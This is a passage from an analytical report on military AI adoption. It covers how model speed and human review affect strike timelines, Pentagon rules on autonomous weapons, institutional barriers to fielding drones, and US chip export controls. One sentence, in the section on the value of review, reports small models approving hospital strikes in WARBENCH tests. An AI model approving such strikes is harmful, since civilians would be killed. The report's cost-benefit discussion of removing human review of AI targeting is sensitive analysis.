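| Nobody reviews the target | 5 min | 25% |
| Model runs ten times as slowly | 4 min 30 s lost | 23% longer |

Once the model is quick enough, a faster chip saves almost no time, but the last row shows that a very slow one can add a substantial delay. If the model has to write a 2,625-token analysis on the small Jetson module, at the 19 tokens a second that NVIDIA measured, its step takes 2.3 minutes instead of half a minute and the chain grows by 9 per cent. This fits the weak form of the hardware explanation.

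Saving time is useful only if it changes whether the strike hits its target. A launcher that drives off 5 minutes after firing escapes every version of the chain in the table, because even the shortest takes 15 minutes. If launchers instead leave at random moments and stay for 30 minutes on average, the chance that one is still there after 20 minutes is 51.3 per cent. The faster model raises this chance to 52.1 per cent, and saving 5 minutes raises it to 60.7 per cent.

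Model speed matters more as forces shorten the other steps between detection and strike, which they have done mostly by moving weapons closer to their targets. If an armed drone is already overhead, for example, the model, the operator's review and the weapon's flight might each take 30 seconds. A model ten times as fast would then cut the total from 90 seconds to 63, or by 30 per cent.

### Steering loops and image queues

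The model accounts for nearly all the delay in a drone's steering loop, because nobody reviews or transmits anything between corrections. The hobby board from earlier sections needs 500 milliseconds per frame without its AI chip. Assuming the camera and motors add 50 milliseconds, a model ten times as fast shortens the loop from 550 milliseconds to 100, or by 82 per cent.

Searching a large archive of images is a different problem because it depends on throughput, the number of images processed per hour. If 100,000 satellite images are waiting and a chip needs one second for each, the queue takes 28 hours to clear and the average image waits 14. A chip ten times as fast saves only 0.9 seconds of processing per image but cuts the average wait to 1.4 hours. Ten of the slower chips working in parallel would cut it by the same amount. A buyer can therefore shorten the wait by adding chips of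 the same speed, but this doesn't help a drone that has to react to a single frame.

Maven's vision models speed up this kind of work, which is one reason estimates of targets processed per day can rise so much while a single strike gets hardly any faster.

### Computers closer to the fighting

Several projects move large computers towards the front. Amazon's cloud division has named the defence firm Anduril its preferred national security provider (Novelly, June 2026, *Anduril and Amazon’s mobile data center venture aims to bring edge computing*). With a similar aim, Bala Selvam and Amazon plan small clusters for battalions in the Pacific pilot that Defense One described in July. Selvam works for special operations forces, whose small teams often operate far from friendly bases. These teams have to carry their equipment, and each radio message can reveal where they are, so they have more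 reason than most units to run models locally.

Being closer to a data centre saves hardly any time by itself. Light takes about 140 milliseconds to travel through fibre from the Pacific headquarters in Hawaii to its second-largest data centre and back, about 0.01 per cent of the 20-minute chain. Sending less data saves more. A 100-megabyte image takes 80 seconds to send over a 10-megabit-per-second link, whereas a short message with the target's type and position takes a fraction of a second. If a local computer took a minute instead of half a minute to find the launcher, but cut transmission from 2 minutes to 10 seconds, the strike would still arrive 80 seconds sooner.

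Chinese writers have considered both remote and local computing. The February 2020 article places analysis in a military cloud with supercomputers, while the 2021 article lists edge computing among the technologies increasingly important for monitoring the battlefield.

Forward computers also make the 30-day target harder to meet. Dotterrer points out that the target requires field hardware that is powerful enough to be useful and flexible enough for models to change often. The model files also have to be sent to the unit. A 20-billion-parameter model at 4 bits is about 10 GB and takes a little over two hours to send over a link of 10 megabits a second. Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 1.4 terabytes, would take 13 days, even if nothing else used the link. A unit would do better to have the largest models flown in on a disk.

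### Rules on human judgment

Directive 3000.09 is the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons. The 2023 version defines them as weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not specify what level is appropriate or require a person to approve each strike.

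US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 requires senior officials to review many autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Some systems are exempt, including supervised defences that protect bases and crewed ships from attacks too sudden or too large for people to handle one by one. A missile 20 km away that flies at 300 metres a second arrives in about 67 seconds, too soon for a five-minute review. In such cases people decide earlier, when they switch on the automatic mode and set its limits.

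In the 20-minute example, a person approves the target, so the weapon is not autonomous under the directive. Dropping that step and letting software choose what to attack would save five minutes per strike, but it would make the weapon autonomous. The force would then normally need the two senior reviews before using it, and approval would take months.

The January strategy could weaken this protection. It doesn't mention Directive 3000.09, but Hegseth orders the AI office to align all existing AI policy guidance with the strategy's aims. He also lists testing and certification among the possible "blockers", and the Barrier Removal Board can waive requirements that are not statutory. The directive is department policy, so on a literal reading the board could waive its reviews. The board could not waive the law of war, which applies regardless of department policy.

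International rules are at an earlier stage. On 21 November 2026, the 128 states in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers, agreed in Geneva to draw up an "international instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons over the next two years. The decision needed every state's consent. Some countries objected to the word "negotiate" and settled for "elaborate", according to the conference president, Julien Thoni, quoted in The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). The instrument should establish which weapons international humanitarian law already forbids and which ones states may keep but regulate.

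Most states wanted a binding agreement. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the lack of a treaty mandate to opposition from the United States and Russia, which have the technology and did not want to commit themselves. The coalition Stop Killer Robots called the outcome "watered-down". During the talks, the International Committee of the Red Cross had urged states, in its statement *Autonomous weapons* (2026), to act now to preserve "meaningful human control". That phrase is more demanding than the Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment", and the experts will have to decide whether either can serve as a rule. With a new model every three months, a force that met the 30-day target would install about eight generations of models before the text is due.

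### What the review is worth

Removing the human review would save eleven times as much time as the faster model in the 20-minute example, so the argument for speed eventually becomes an argument for removing the review. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often the software is wrong. Suppose it proposes 100 targets, of which 10 are mistakes such as civilian buildings, and the reviewer catches 8 of the 10. Without the review, the missiles arrive five minutes sooner and hit about eight more real launchers, but they also hit eight more wrong targets. If only 2 of the 100 proposals were mistakes, the force would hit nine more launchers and fewer than two more wrong targets, although each wrong strike could still kill civilians.

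Nobody has published error rates for current targeting software that would show which case is closer to the truth. Maven's early errors and the hospital strikes that small models approved in the WARBENCH tests are reasons for caution.

A force can also save the same five minutes and keep the review by having staff choose and prepare the weapon while the reviewer checks the target. Staff then waste some preparation on the targets that the reviewer rejects, which are 8 in every 100 in the first version of the example.

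Faster AI can reduce the time people spend reviewing each target, even if nobody decides to abolish the review. At five minutes per target, one person can check 144 targets in a twelve-hour shift, so seven people can cover the 1,000 candidates a day that an official credited to Maven's vision models. The 5,000 a day credited to language models would need 35 people. If the staff stayed at seven, they would have one minute per target.

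The reviewer may also depend on the software being checked. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, from INSS, a research institute of the US National Defense University, argues that AI now shapes how military staff acquire, filter and act on knowledge. A reviewer who sees only the images a model selected can reject a bad target but cannot notice a better one that the model left out. An enemy can exploit this too, and CNA found that Chinese writers expect armies to manipulate each other's data and algorithms. If the enemy has done so, a commander who skips the review to save time would act sooner on manipulated information.

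Critics also fear that faster decisions will make wars start or spread more easily. An article in the Chinese military newspaper PLA Daily (2020) warns that AI leaves an opponent less time to respond, so each side is more tempted to strike first. It describes systems that would lock on to missile silos and aircraft carriers as soon as fighting began. It also compares the arms race to a prisoner's dilemma, in which every power fields unreliable systems because none wants to risk falling behind.

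Hegseth's strategy accepts some of this risk in order to move quickly. Jia and Wang (2020) reply in more detail in *人工智能技术对战争形态的影响及其战略意义*, an article in a Peking University journal. They agree that AI speeds up Boyd's loop, but see AI as a set of tools that improve the weapons and networks armies already use. In their view, AI strengthens the great powers' conventional deterrence and leaves nuclear deterrence intact, because it does not change the threat of retaliation on which nuclear stability rests.

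The two Chinese articles disagree mainly about whether fast conventional strikes can be kept away from nuclear forces. Jia and Wang's argument works if AI-guided missiles hit tanks and artillery, but fails if the same missiles threaten silos or their command posts, because the other side may then fear losing its ability to retaliate and have only minutes to decide what to do. A force could require a longer human review for targets connected with nuclear weapons and still shorten the time from detection to strike for all other targets.

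## Do military institutions slow AI more than hardware does?

Institutional explanations of how fast militaries adopt AI focus mostly on the five to ten years that Western weapons programmes typically take. Armies can buy the same chips and download the same models, so if some adopt AI much sooner than others, the reason may be how they buy equipment, train people and promote officers.

### Money and organisational change

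The best-known theory behind this view is adoption-capacity theory, developed by Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official. In *The Diffusion of Military Power*, Horowitz (2010) argues that a state adopting a new way of fighting needs the money to buy or build the technology, and an organisation that can change its recruiting, training or operations to suit. According to Strategic Studies Quarterly's review of the book, Horowitz treats nuclear weapons as very expensive but fairly easy for an organisation to absorb, and carrier warfare as both expensive and hard to absorb. Suicide bombing needs little equipment, yet older groups such as the Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA never took it up. Horowitz attributes this to how much they would have had to change.

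Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, applies the theory to AI. Adoption becomes harder if the hardware is expensive, if only armed forces have a use for the technology, or if the technology threatens the task an organisation sees as its purpose or the status of its leading people. The British navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918, but because it was committed to battleships, it saw carriers mainly as a source of spotter planes. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships and used carriers as mobile airfields.

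Horowitz expected Project Maven to be fairly easy to adopt, because software that sorts drone video does not threaten prestigious jobs or change how the services are structured. He thought trouble was more likely where AI threatened crewed aircraft. His example is the X-47B, a drone that could land on a carrier by itself, which the US military declined to fund. Maven's growth to more than 100,000 users fits his prediction. The growth fits the hardware explanation equally well, because Maven runs in cloud data centres and most of its users need no new computer.

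The institutional and hardware explanations also overlap because Horowitz's theory includes the unit cost of hardware as a variable. Evidence that expensive chips slow adoption would therefore support both. In 2018 Horowitz attributed most of that cost to training and noted that a finished algorithm needs far less computing power. That is still true of a drone's object detector, but less so of a large language model, which may need a rack of chips for every answer.

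### Spreading a technology

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding also argues, in *The Innovation Fallacy* (2024), that the countries that gain most from a major technology are those that spread it widely, whoever invented it. In 1907 American factories had more than twice the machine power per worker of British or German ones, although the United States did not make the most sophisticated machinery. Ding attributes this lead to a broad supply of ordinary mechanical engineers and shared standards for parts such as screw threads.

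*Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) extends the argument to armed forces by comparing AI with electricity. Both are general-purpose technologies, which keep improving, have many uses, and deliver their full benefit only when other equipment changes around them. Factories that only replaced a steam engine with an electric motor saved little energy. The main gains came after they rebuilt their power systems so that each machine had its own motor. Ding and Dafoe therefore expect the military effects of AI to be broad but slow, and to favour forces that can draw on a strong civilian industry. Russia pioneered electronic countermeasures in combat in 1904, but its weak electrical industry kept it from making full use of electricity in war. Its output of electricity per person did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930.

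Horowitz thought AI might spread quickly because companies develop it for profit, which would narrow the gap between stronger and weaker armies. Ding and Dafoe expect the gap to last because a weak industry slows every use of the technology. Russia's drones partly support Horowitz, because Russia gets Jetson modules through the grey market and fields them in large numbers. But the drones are weak evidence about whether Russia could apply AI across its logistics, intelligence and staff work.

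Ding's evidence covers national economies over decades, whereas an army has one main budget and one chain of command. Ding ranks American businesses far ahead of Chinese ones in spreading technologies such as cloud computing, and counts 159 American universities able to train AI engineers against 29 in China. If that is right, the obstacles to AI in the US military are more likely to be inside the Pentagon or in the factories that supply it than in the wider American economy.

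### Eight barriers

Steckler, a former US Army aviation officer, looked for those obstacles in the paper published in August 2026, using autonomous drones as a case study. The paper draws on Steckler's service and on interviews with people in the Pentagon, Ukraine's armed forces, defence companies and universities. It sorts the obstacles into eight overlapping groups.

| Barrier | What it covers | What Steckler expects in a major war |
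|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | Models, data, and size, weight and power | More money and talent, but the hardest problems may remain |
| Cultural inertia | Resistance inside the services | Persists early on, then gives way |
| Bureaucratic processes | Rules for buying and approving | Speed up |
| Political obstacles | Congress, lobbying, public protest | Among the first to fall |
| Industrial challenges | Factories, workers, parts | Output rises, but high labour costs and reliance on Chinese parts remain |
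| Testing and evaluation | Proof that a system works safely | Faster, with a minimum standard |
| Integration complexities | Training, doctrine, airspace, supplies | Still difficult, however urgent the need |
| Oversight constraints | Human approval of missions and force | Some steps speed up, but commanders keep their authority |

Steckler does not rank the barriers, but for cheap drones the biggest are probably culture, bureaucracy, industry and integration. Congress broadly supports faster buying. Steckler thinks testing by troops may be enough for a cheap system with a narrow job.

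The main example of a cultural obstacle is the US Army's attempt to pair Apache helicopters with drones. A task force that did so in Iraq in 2006 raised mission success from 80 per cent to as much as 95, according to the brigade's commander. From 2014 the Army paired Apaches with the Shadow, an ageing reconnaissance drone, mainly to give helicopter pilots an extra pair of eyes. Crews began leaving their Shadows behind on deployments, but the programme lasted until 2025. In 2016 the general in charge of the Army's aviation centre showed the concern for status that Horowitz described when he dismissed calls for more drones, warning that "you start taking away from manned platforms". Hardware was also a problem, because the Shadow was slow to launch and could not fly in wind and rain that an Apache could handle.

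The Pentagon launched the Replicator Initiative in 2023 to field several thousand autonomous drones within 18 to 24 months. By the August 2025 deadline, it had delivered only hundreds. Most were Switchblades, which cost about $100,000 each, while most disposable drones in Ukraine cost under $1,000. Two officials who worked on Replicator told Steckler that the purchasing process was a key cause of these results. The initiative had no budget of its own, so it spent the military services' money through their existing contracts. A committee of the services chose the aircraft, and two offices managed the Switchblade, one for the aircraft and one for its munition.

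The industrial barrier is a shortage of basic hardware. American drone makers lack cheap motors, batteries and simple control chips because China makes most of them and the United States restricts Chinese parts in weapons. The shortage does not extend to AI chips, which the United States and its allies dominate. One manufacturer, an interested party, estimated that components for American-built drones are "literally 100 times more expensive". American labour also costs more. A Ukrainian electronics firm pays its average worker about $500 a month, roughly a tenth of comparable American pay.

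The clearest case of failed integration came in 2024, when the captain of a US warship put off installing an AI software update during the fighting with Yemen's Houthi forces because of uncertainty about using the system in combat. The ship's computers could presumably run the update, so the delay was not caused by a lack of hardware or a pending purchase. The captain may have been right to wait, since nobody had trained the crew to rely on the system under fire.

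Size, weight and power fall within only the first of Steckler's eight barriers, technical problems. But hardware matters more than that count suggests, because Steckler treats technical feasibility as a condition for everything else. Large uncrewed aircraft that fly alongside fighter jets will probably soon have enough computing power for capable autonomy. Small disposable drones still need major improvements in models, batteries and computing efficiency, so reforming the Pentagon would not be enough on its own to give them that autonomy.

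Steckler's method explains well how delays arise, but it cannot show how many months each barrier adds. The notes cite seven interviewees, and most of the detailed examples are programmes that stalled. The Pentagon has moved faster in at least one case. SpektreWorks, a company with perhaps 15 employees, won a $30 million contract in summer 2025 to build LUCAS, a cheap attack drone copied from Iran's Shahed, and the drone was flying in combat less than a year later. The Pentagon had earlier failed to get the thousands of drones planned under Replicator within two years.

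### What a war would change

Steckler forecasts that a total war with a country such as China would remove political and bureaucratic barriers first, and Ukraine's experience gives this some support. Before 2022, Ukraine took one to two years to test and approve an uncrewed system, and it has since cut this to as little as two weeks. A soldier told Steckler that if something goes wrong, "we simply stop using it". That approach suits drones that cost a few hundred dollars and carry no crew.

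Other barriers have persisted through more than four years of full-scale war. Ukraine still depends on Chinese drone parts, and it trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025 despite having more autonomous technology. Integrating decades-old F-16 fighters also took time. The United States agreed in May 2023 to send them, the first arrived 15 months later, and Ukraine needed several more months to fly them consistently. Steckler based the forecast partly on Ukraine's experience, so Ukraine is not an independent test of it.

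Removing a barrier doesn't always speed up adoption. In May 2025 the Pentagon cut its weapons-testing office's staff by nearly 74 per cent and its budget by 80 per cent. If troops receive systems they have no reason to trust as a result, more captains may postpone their updates. *AI and autonomy in contested operations* (Daniels, 2026) likewise treats buying AI for places with poor connections and building troops' trust in it as separate challenges. An article in War on the Rocks, a defence commentary site, argues that clearing away rules was necessary but that the Pentagon now has to build up its policies, workforce and infrastructure, or a few early-adopting offices will remain the only users.

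### Three ways of buying weapons

Ruzic compares how the West, Russia and China procure weapons. In the West, officials fix a weapon's requirements early, then test, document and certify it against them. This protects the law, alliance standards and public accountability, but it yields small numbers of expensive weapons. Russia sends weapons to the front sooner and uses the results to improve the next production run. Engineers at ZALA, which makes the Lancet, respond within weeks when operators report too little range or explosive power. China, in Ruzic's account, combines advanced technology with fast deployment. Its policy of military-civil fusion moves commercial AI into military use, the state sets technical standards for both sectors, and investment continues in peacetime.

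Ruzic mainly argues that constraint makes weapons more effective, because a force that cannot afford perfection learns to build cheaply and adapt quickly. The evidence for Russia rests heavily on the Lancet, whose hit rate comes partly from Russian claims and from a website that counts few failures. The evidence for China is thinner, because the Chinese model is, as Ruzic concedes, deduced from outside indicators. One is a March 2026 exercise with a swarm of drone boats, which shows that China can demonstrate the technology but not how quickly its forces buy it. Ding's findings point the other way. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (2024) reports that China's ability to spread technology trails well behind its ability to invent it. Ding studied businesses rather than the armed forces, but military-civil fusion depends on those businesses.

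Ruzic also accepts that scarcity can make weapons worse when it cuts off technology or talent, and says that only operational pressure to be fast and cheap drives useful adaptation. The Russian case doesn't fit this well, because sanctions limit technology, and Ruzic reports that blocking Western components disrupts Russian production and lowers quality. War is a simpler explanation for the speed of adaptation. Russia and Ukraine are fighting for territory and adapting within weeks, while the Western forces in the comparison are not fighting on that scale. A poor army at peace would be a better test of whether constraint alone is enough, but Ruzic does not examine one.

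Ruzic treats Ukraine separately, as a wartime system for turning commercial technology into weapons. Charities and public fundraising pay for urgent needs within days. Brave1, a government programme, moves civilian drones, vision software and jamming equipment to the front within weeks. Developers work close to the units and send them software updates during the fighting, and small firms, volunteers and soldiers design equipment together. Ruzic thinks other countries could copy some of these practices, such as placing engineers with units, but could not copy the whole system without a comparable war.

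### Buying by cost per effect

Ruzic's most concrete proposal is that programme managers report cost per effect, the total cost of a programme divided by its confirmed results in battle. In Ruzic's example, a $30 million Reaper drone that destroys 100 targets costs $300,000 per target, while a loitering munition that destroys one target costs $30,000. By this measure, the munition is ten times more cost-effective.

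The calculation assumes that every munition destroys its target. In LostArmour's count of Lancet strikes, 738 of 2,806 launches did, which raises the cost per destroyed target to about $114,000. If another 1,400 failed launches went unrecorded, it would be about $171,000, and the advantage would then shrink from ten times to less than two. The calculation also leaves out the Reaper's missiles and crew, and the separate reconnaissance drone that often finds targets for the Lancet. A Reaper spends much of its time on surveillance, which a count of destroyed targets doesn't measure.

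Cost per effect is more useful for comparing similar weapons. A buyer who looks only at a small detector's accuracy may reject a $300 guidance module because a larger model scores higher. The module cuts an average pilot's cost per hit by about two-thirds, so a buyer who uses cost per effect would order it. The choice of measure can therefore determine which computers reach the front.

Ruzic recognises that peacetime forces have no battlefield results to count, so the proposal depends on standing agreements to test weapons with allies at war, such as Ukraine. The same article presents Replicator as a model for fast purchasing because of its planned timetable, but Steckler found that the programme delivered hundreds of drones instead of thousands.

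### Can hardware and institutions be separated?

Many hardware limits in the field began as purchasing decisions. Suppose the speed of a 25-watt computing module doubles every three years. If a programme chooses its module at the start and takes six years to field it, troops receive one a quarter as fast as those then on sale, which looks to them like a hardware shortage. A contract for 8 GB modules also rules out running a 20-billion-parameter model for as long as the force keeps them. The age of the installed model then depends on approval rules, despite the Pentagon's thirty-day target for new models.

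Hardware limits can also look like institutional caution, as when a commander refuses a drone because its battery lasts only ten minutes. The Army's pilots had good reasons for neglecting the Shadow drone, and it stayed in service for years, despite being a poor machine, because the Army's leaders refused to listen.

The delay can be divided at the date when a suitable computer first went on sale. Hardware and the models account for the time before that date, and the institution accounts for the time after it, including its decision on whether to buy. On Dotterrer's twelve-month estimate for consumer hardware, technology would account for one year of a programme that takes five to ten years, and the institution for the other four to nine. Technology's share is larger for a small drone.

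The table lists four American cases. CNAS's *GenAI.mil and Three Implications for National Security’s AI Era* (2026) is the source for the GenAI.mil figures and also reports that the site opened only 54 days after the order to build it. Defence Industry Europe's *Auterion to deliver 33,000 AI drone strike kits to Ukraine* is the source for the guidance kit contract.

| Case | Hardware needed | Change for the users | Uptake |
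|---|---|---|---|
| GenAI.mil | An ordinary networked computer | Small | 1.7 million active users by August 2026 |
| Auterion kits, which the Pentagon bought for Ukraine | A guidance kit, about $1,500 | Small, as the pilots already fly drones | 33,000 ordered in one contract |
| Replicator drones for US forces | A new drone, often about $100,000 | Large, with no new doctrine to guide units | Hundreds in two years |
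| AI update on a US warship | Already on board | The crew must rely on it in combat | Captain postponed it |

GenAI.mil, the kits and Replicator don't show whether hardware or institutions slow adoption more, because the cases with easy hardware also required little of the organisation. Only the warship case separates the two explanations, and it is a single anecdote in which the institution caused the delay. GenAI.mil does show that the Pentagon can adopt AI quickly. It reached about 42 per cent of the defence workforce in under a year, helped by a direct order from the top and a task that desk workers already did.

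### The same modules in different armies

The contract with Auterion, an American-German software company, is the closest thing to a direct comparison. In 2025 the Pentagon agreed to pay about $50 million for the 33,000 kits, roughly the price of 500 Switchblades. RBC-Ukraine's *Unprecedented boost* (2025) reports that the kits were due by the end of that year and describes them mainly as equipment for interceptor drones, while Auterion calls them strike kits. In July 2026 Auterion and the Ukrainian maker SkyFall began delivering another 50,000 drones with the same guidance technology. A defence source told Janes that the German government was funding them.

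The Pentagon could therefore find the money, a supplier and a suitable module for a foreign army faster than it could equip its own. Neither the price nor the availability of AI hardware explains that gap. Ukraine already had drones and trained pilots and needed them daily, whereas US forces would have had to create the units as well as buy the equipment. Some of the gap reflects less urgent need rather than bureaucratic failure, since no American brigade was losing ground for lack of guided drones.

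Russia and Ukraine are a better comparison because both are at war and use Jetson modules. Steckler reports that senior Ukrainian officials at first resisted small FPV drones, and later fibre-optic ones, because they seemed low-tech. Russia gained an early advantage before demand from the front overcame this resistance. The institution caused the delay, but what it delayed was the adoption of airframes and cable, which don't need AI.

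Officials are harder to blame for Ukraine's slower adoption of AI guidance. Russian Lancets already contained Jetson modules in 2023, and by 2025 Ukraine could approve a new drone in weeks and buy guidance for a few hundred dollars. Yet Stepanenko found that AI drones were still not in large-scale use in June 2025. The army was eager to try the modules, but Ukraine still had to wait for better tracking software.

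## Do chip export controls cover inference as well as training?

Russia fits NVIDIA's Jetson modules to its drones, although the United States bars their sale to Russia. NVIDIA also needs a US licence to sell an H200, one of its data-centre chips, to a company in China. The two restrictions come from different rules, and the rules based on chip performance cover the H200 but not the Jetson modules. If hardware determines how quickly armed forces adopt AI, export controls are the most direct way for one country to slow another's adoption, so it matters which hardware they cover.

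### How US rules score a chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes export rules, gives each chip a score called total processing performance:

total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the numbers

A chip that performs 600 trillion 8-bit operations a second scores 4,800, and so does one that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second. If a chip handles several bit lengths, its highest score counts.

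The bureau also calculates performance density, which is the score divided by the processor's area in square millimetres. Without a density test, a company could sell small chips that each score below the limit, and a buyer could link many of them to match a large one. The table gives the limits that the bureau adopted in October 2023 for exports to China, Russia and many other countries.

| Chip marketed for | Score | Density | What the exporter needs |
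|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres | 4,800 or more | any | licence |
| Data centres | 1,600 to 4,799 | 5.92 or more | licence |
| Data centres | 2,400 to 4,799 | 1.6 to 5.91 | licence, or in some cases advance notice |
| Data centres | 1,600 to 2,399 | 3.2 to 5.91 | licence, or in some cases advance notice |
| Anything else | 4,800 or more | any | licence, or in some cases advance notice |
| Anything else | below 4,800 | any | nothing under these limits |

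The lowest limit, 1,600, applies only to data-centre chips. For gaming, car and robot chips, the limit is three times as high, at 4,800. NVIDIA's RTX 4090 gaming card scores about 5,300, which exceeds that limit.

### Data-centre chips used for inference

None of these limits depends on what the buyer will do with the chip, so in data centres the controls cover inference as well as training, contrary to a common claim. An H100 scores about 15,800, more than three times the highest limit, and a Chinese company would face the same restriction whether it wanted the chip to run a chatbot or to train a model. The limits also cover smaller chips meant mainly for inference. NVIDIA's L4, a 72-watt card for running models and processing video, scores about 1,940, but its density of 6.6 exceeds the 5.92 limit.

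The original rule of October 2022 covered inference less completely than the 2023 rule. It applied to chips that scored 4,800 or more and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. NVIDIA responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its A100 and H100 with slower links. Slow links hold back training, in which thousands of chips constantly exchange results, but an H800 could run a model that fits on one chip about as fast as an H100 could. The 2023 rule dropped the test of link speed, so the A800 and H800 then needed a licence.

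The bureau's explanation of the 2023 rule refers to China's use of chips in the "development and deployment" of AI models, and deployment includes running them. But its officials were more worried about training. In the same document, they asked the public how to narrow the limits to chips that would raise concerns about training large AI systems. They also considered exempting products that combine up to 256 AI processors but can send almost no data outside the group. Such a product could run a frontier model for many users but would be nearly useless for training one.

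### The H20

NVIDIA designed its H20 chip for China to stay just below the 2023 limits. Its processing performance score is 2,368, and a score of 2,400 would have required a licence. The chip is as large as the H100, about 814 square millimetres, which keeps its performance density (the score divided by the chip's area) at 2.9, below the limit of 3.2 for chips with lower scores. The rule did not limit memory bandwidth, which determines how fast a chip can generate text for one user, and the H20 had more bandwidth than the H100.

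The table shows the estimated effect on a 70-billion-parameter model like Llama 3, stored at 8 bits per parameter and running on a single chip. The last column shows how many 2,000-token conversations fit in the memory left after loading the model.

| Chip | Score | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Tokens per second, one user | Conversations at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 96 GB | 4.0 TB/s | 57 | about 40 |
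| H100 | about 15,800 | 80 GB | 3.4 TB/s | 48 | about 15 |
| H200 | about 15,800 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | 69 | about 108 |

The H20 has 15 per cent of the H100's arithmetic speed, but it can write text about a fifth faster and hold more than twice as many conversations in memory at once. These figures are maximums calculated from the chips' specifications, and a company with many H100s would spread the model over several of them to get more memory. The H20 takes nearly seven times as long to read a prompt at peak speed, and a training run would need nearly seven times as many H20s as H100s. The export limits therefore made it hard for China to use the H20 for training, but they allowed sales of one of the best chips available for writing long answers.

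That gap became more important as models began to reason at length before answering, since most of that work is decoding, where the H20 is strongest.

### Memory controls and the changes of 2025

The US government's first response was to restrict high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips mounted beside the processor. Almost every leading AI chip depends on it. In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) made the stacks a controlled item in their own right. The rule covers stacks with a bandwidth above 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre, which included every stack then in production.

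This control applied to memory that Chinese chipmakers would buy for their own processors. It did not stop sales of the H20, because NVIDIA had already mounted the memory on the finished chip, but it seems to have severely limited Chinese production. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, cites the research firm SemiAnalysis's estimate that Huawei could make 300,000 of its 910C chips in 2026, with memory as the bottleneck. Bloomberg's estimate was 600,000, plus 100,000 of a newer type. The two estimates differ so much that the size of the effect is uncertain.

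In April 2025 the government told NVIDIA that it needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any other chip with the same memory bandwidth or link speed. Officials notified the company directly, without changing the published limits. NVIDIA took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments.

In July NVIDIA announced that the government would grant licences after all, and in August it agreed to give the government 15 per cent of its revenue from the sales. Chinese officials then discouraged their own companies from buying the chip. On 8 December President Trump said that the US would also allow sales of the H200 and AMD's MI325X to China in return for a 25 per cent fee, according to the legal news site JD Supra. The H200 scores nearly seven times as much as the H20 and has faster memory. In eight months, the government went from blocking a chip that was good only for inference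 to allowing one that was good for both inference and training.

### The January 2026 rule on the H200

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the announcement into effect on 15 January. The H200 still needs a licence for China, but the bureau now decides each application on its merits instead of presuming that it will refuse. To qualify for this review, a chip must score less than 21,000 and have less than 6,500 gigabytes a second of total memory bandwidth. The MI325X, at about 20,900 and 6,000 gigabytes a second, only just qualifies. NVIDIA's newer B200 exceeds both limits.

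The rule therefore includes a limit on memory bandwidth, which the 2023 rule lacked. But this limit only determines which applications receive the more lenient review. The published limits that determine whether a chip needs a licence still depend on arithmetic and density, so another chip like the H20 would need no licence unless officials intervened.

An exporter also has to meet a long list of conditions:

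- Exports of each chip to China may not exceed half the amount that its maker has shipped to US customers for use in the United States.
- Sales to China may not delay American orders or take factory capacity from American customers.
- An independent laboratory in the United States has to test a sample from each shipment.
- The buyer may not be a military or military-intelligence user, and may not give one remote access to the chips.
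- The buyer has to describe its security measures and list remote users from China, Russia, Iran and several other countries.

The text explicitly mentions inference, requiring a Chinese company that rents out the chips to control its customers' access for both "AI model training and inference". Those that provide or rent this computing may not share the weights of models trained on the chips with users the exporter has not disclosed, unless the bureau agrees. Read literally, this would stop a customer from publishing an open-weight model trained on rented H200s. The bureau would probably struggle to enforce that on Chinese developers, who often publish their weights.

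CNAS estimates that NVIDIA had sold two million H200s, 85 per cent of them to American users, so the cap would let China buy up to 850,000. Adding AMD's chip brings the total to the equivalent of about 890,000 H200s, more than twice the 390,000 or so that CNAS expects Chinese factories to produce in 2026. If the government also approved older chips below the limits, the total could reach 2.3 million.

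CNAS argues that the safeguards are "almost entirely unenforceable". Chips can change hands inside China, and Chinese law requires companies to help the armed forces, so a Chinese cloud provider is unlikely to report a military customer to Washington. CNAS also cites a study that found that nearly three-quarters of the organisations that won several AI contracts from the Chinese military were civilian firms with no declared state ownership. Checking whether a buyer is military would therefore miss many of the military's suppliers.

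The government argues that sales keep foreign customers dependent on American technology. In a press release from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), its head, Jeffrey Kessler, said that controlled sales of the H200 "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem". CNAS concedes that if American computing capacity keeps tripling every year while exports to China stay fixed, the American lead will still widen. But it doubts that exports would stay fixed, because chipmakers would then ask to sell more advanced models.

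Beijing has so far limited sales more than Washington has. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reports that in July 2026 more Chinese buyers had US licences but hardly any chips had arrived. The first deliveries reached ByteDance and Tencent in August, under import licences that China grants case by case. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each company's US allowance is thought to be up to 100,000 chips, most of which have to stay outside mainland China. By then Chinese chips had taken much of the market. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Kessler had pressed staff to approve sales faster.

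### Remote access

A Chinese developer can also use an American chip without importing it, by renting time on one in another country. An interim rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides a large amount of computing to companies based in China or other countries under US arms embargoes. The threshold is a combined score of 12 million, at one site or across linked sites. Data centres that already provide that much have 90 days to get a licence.

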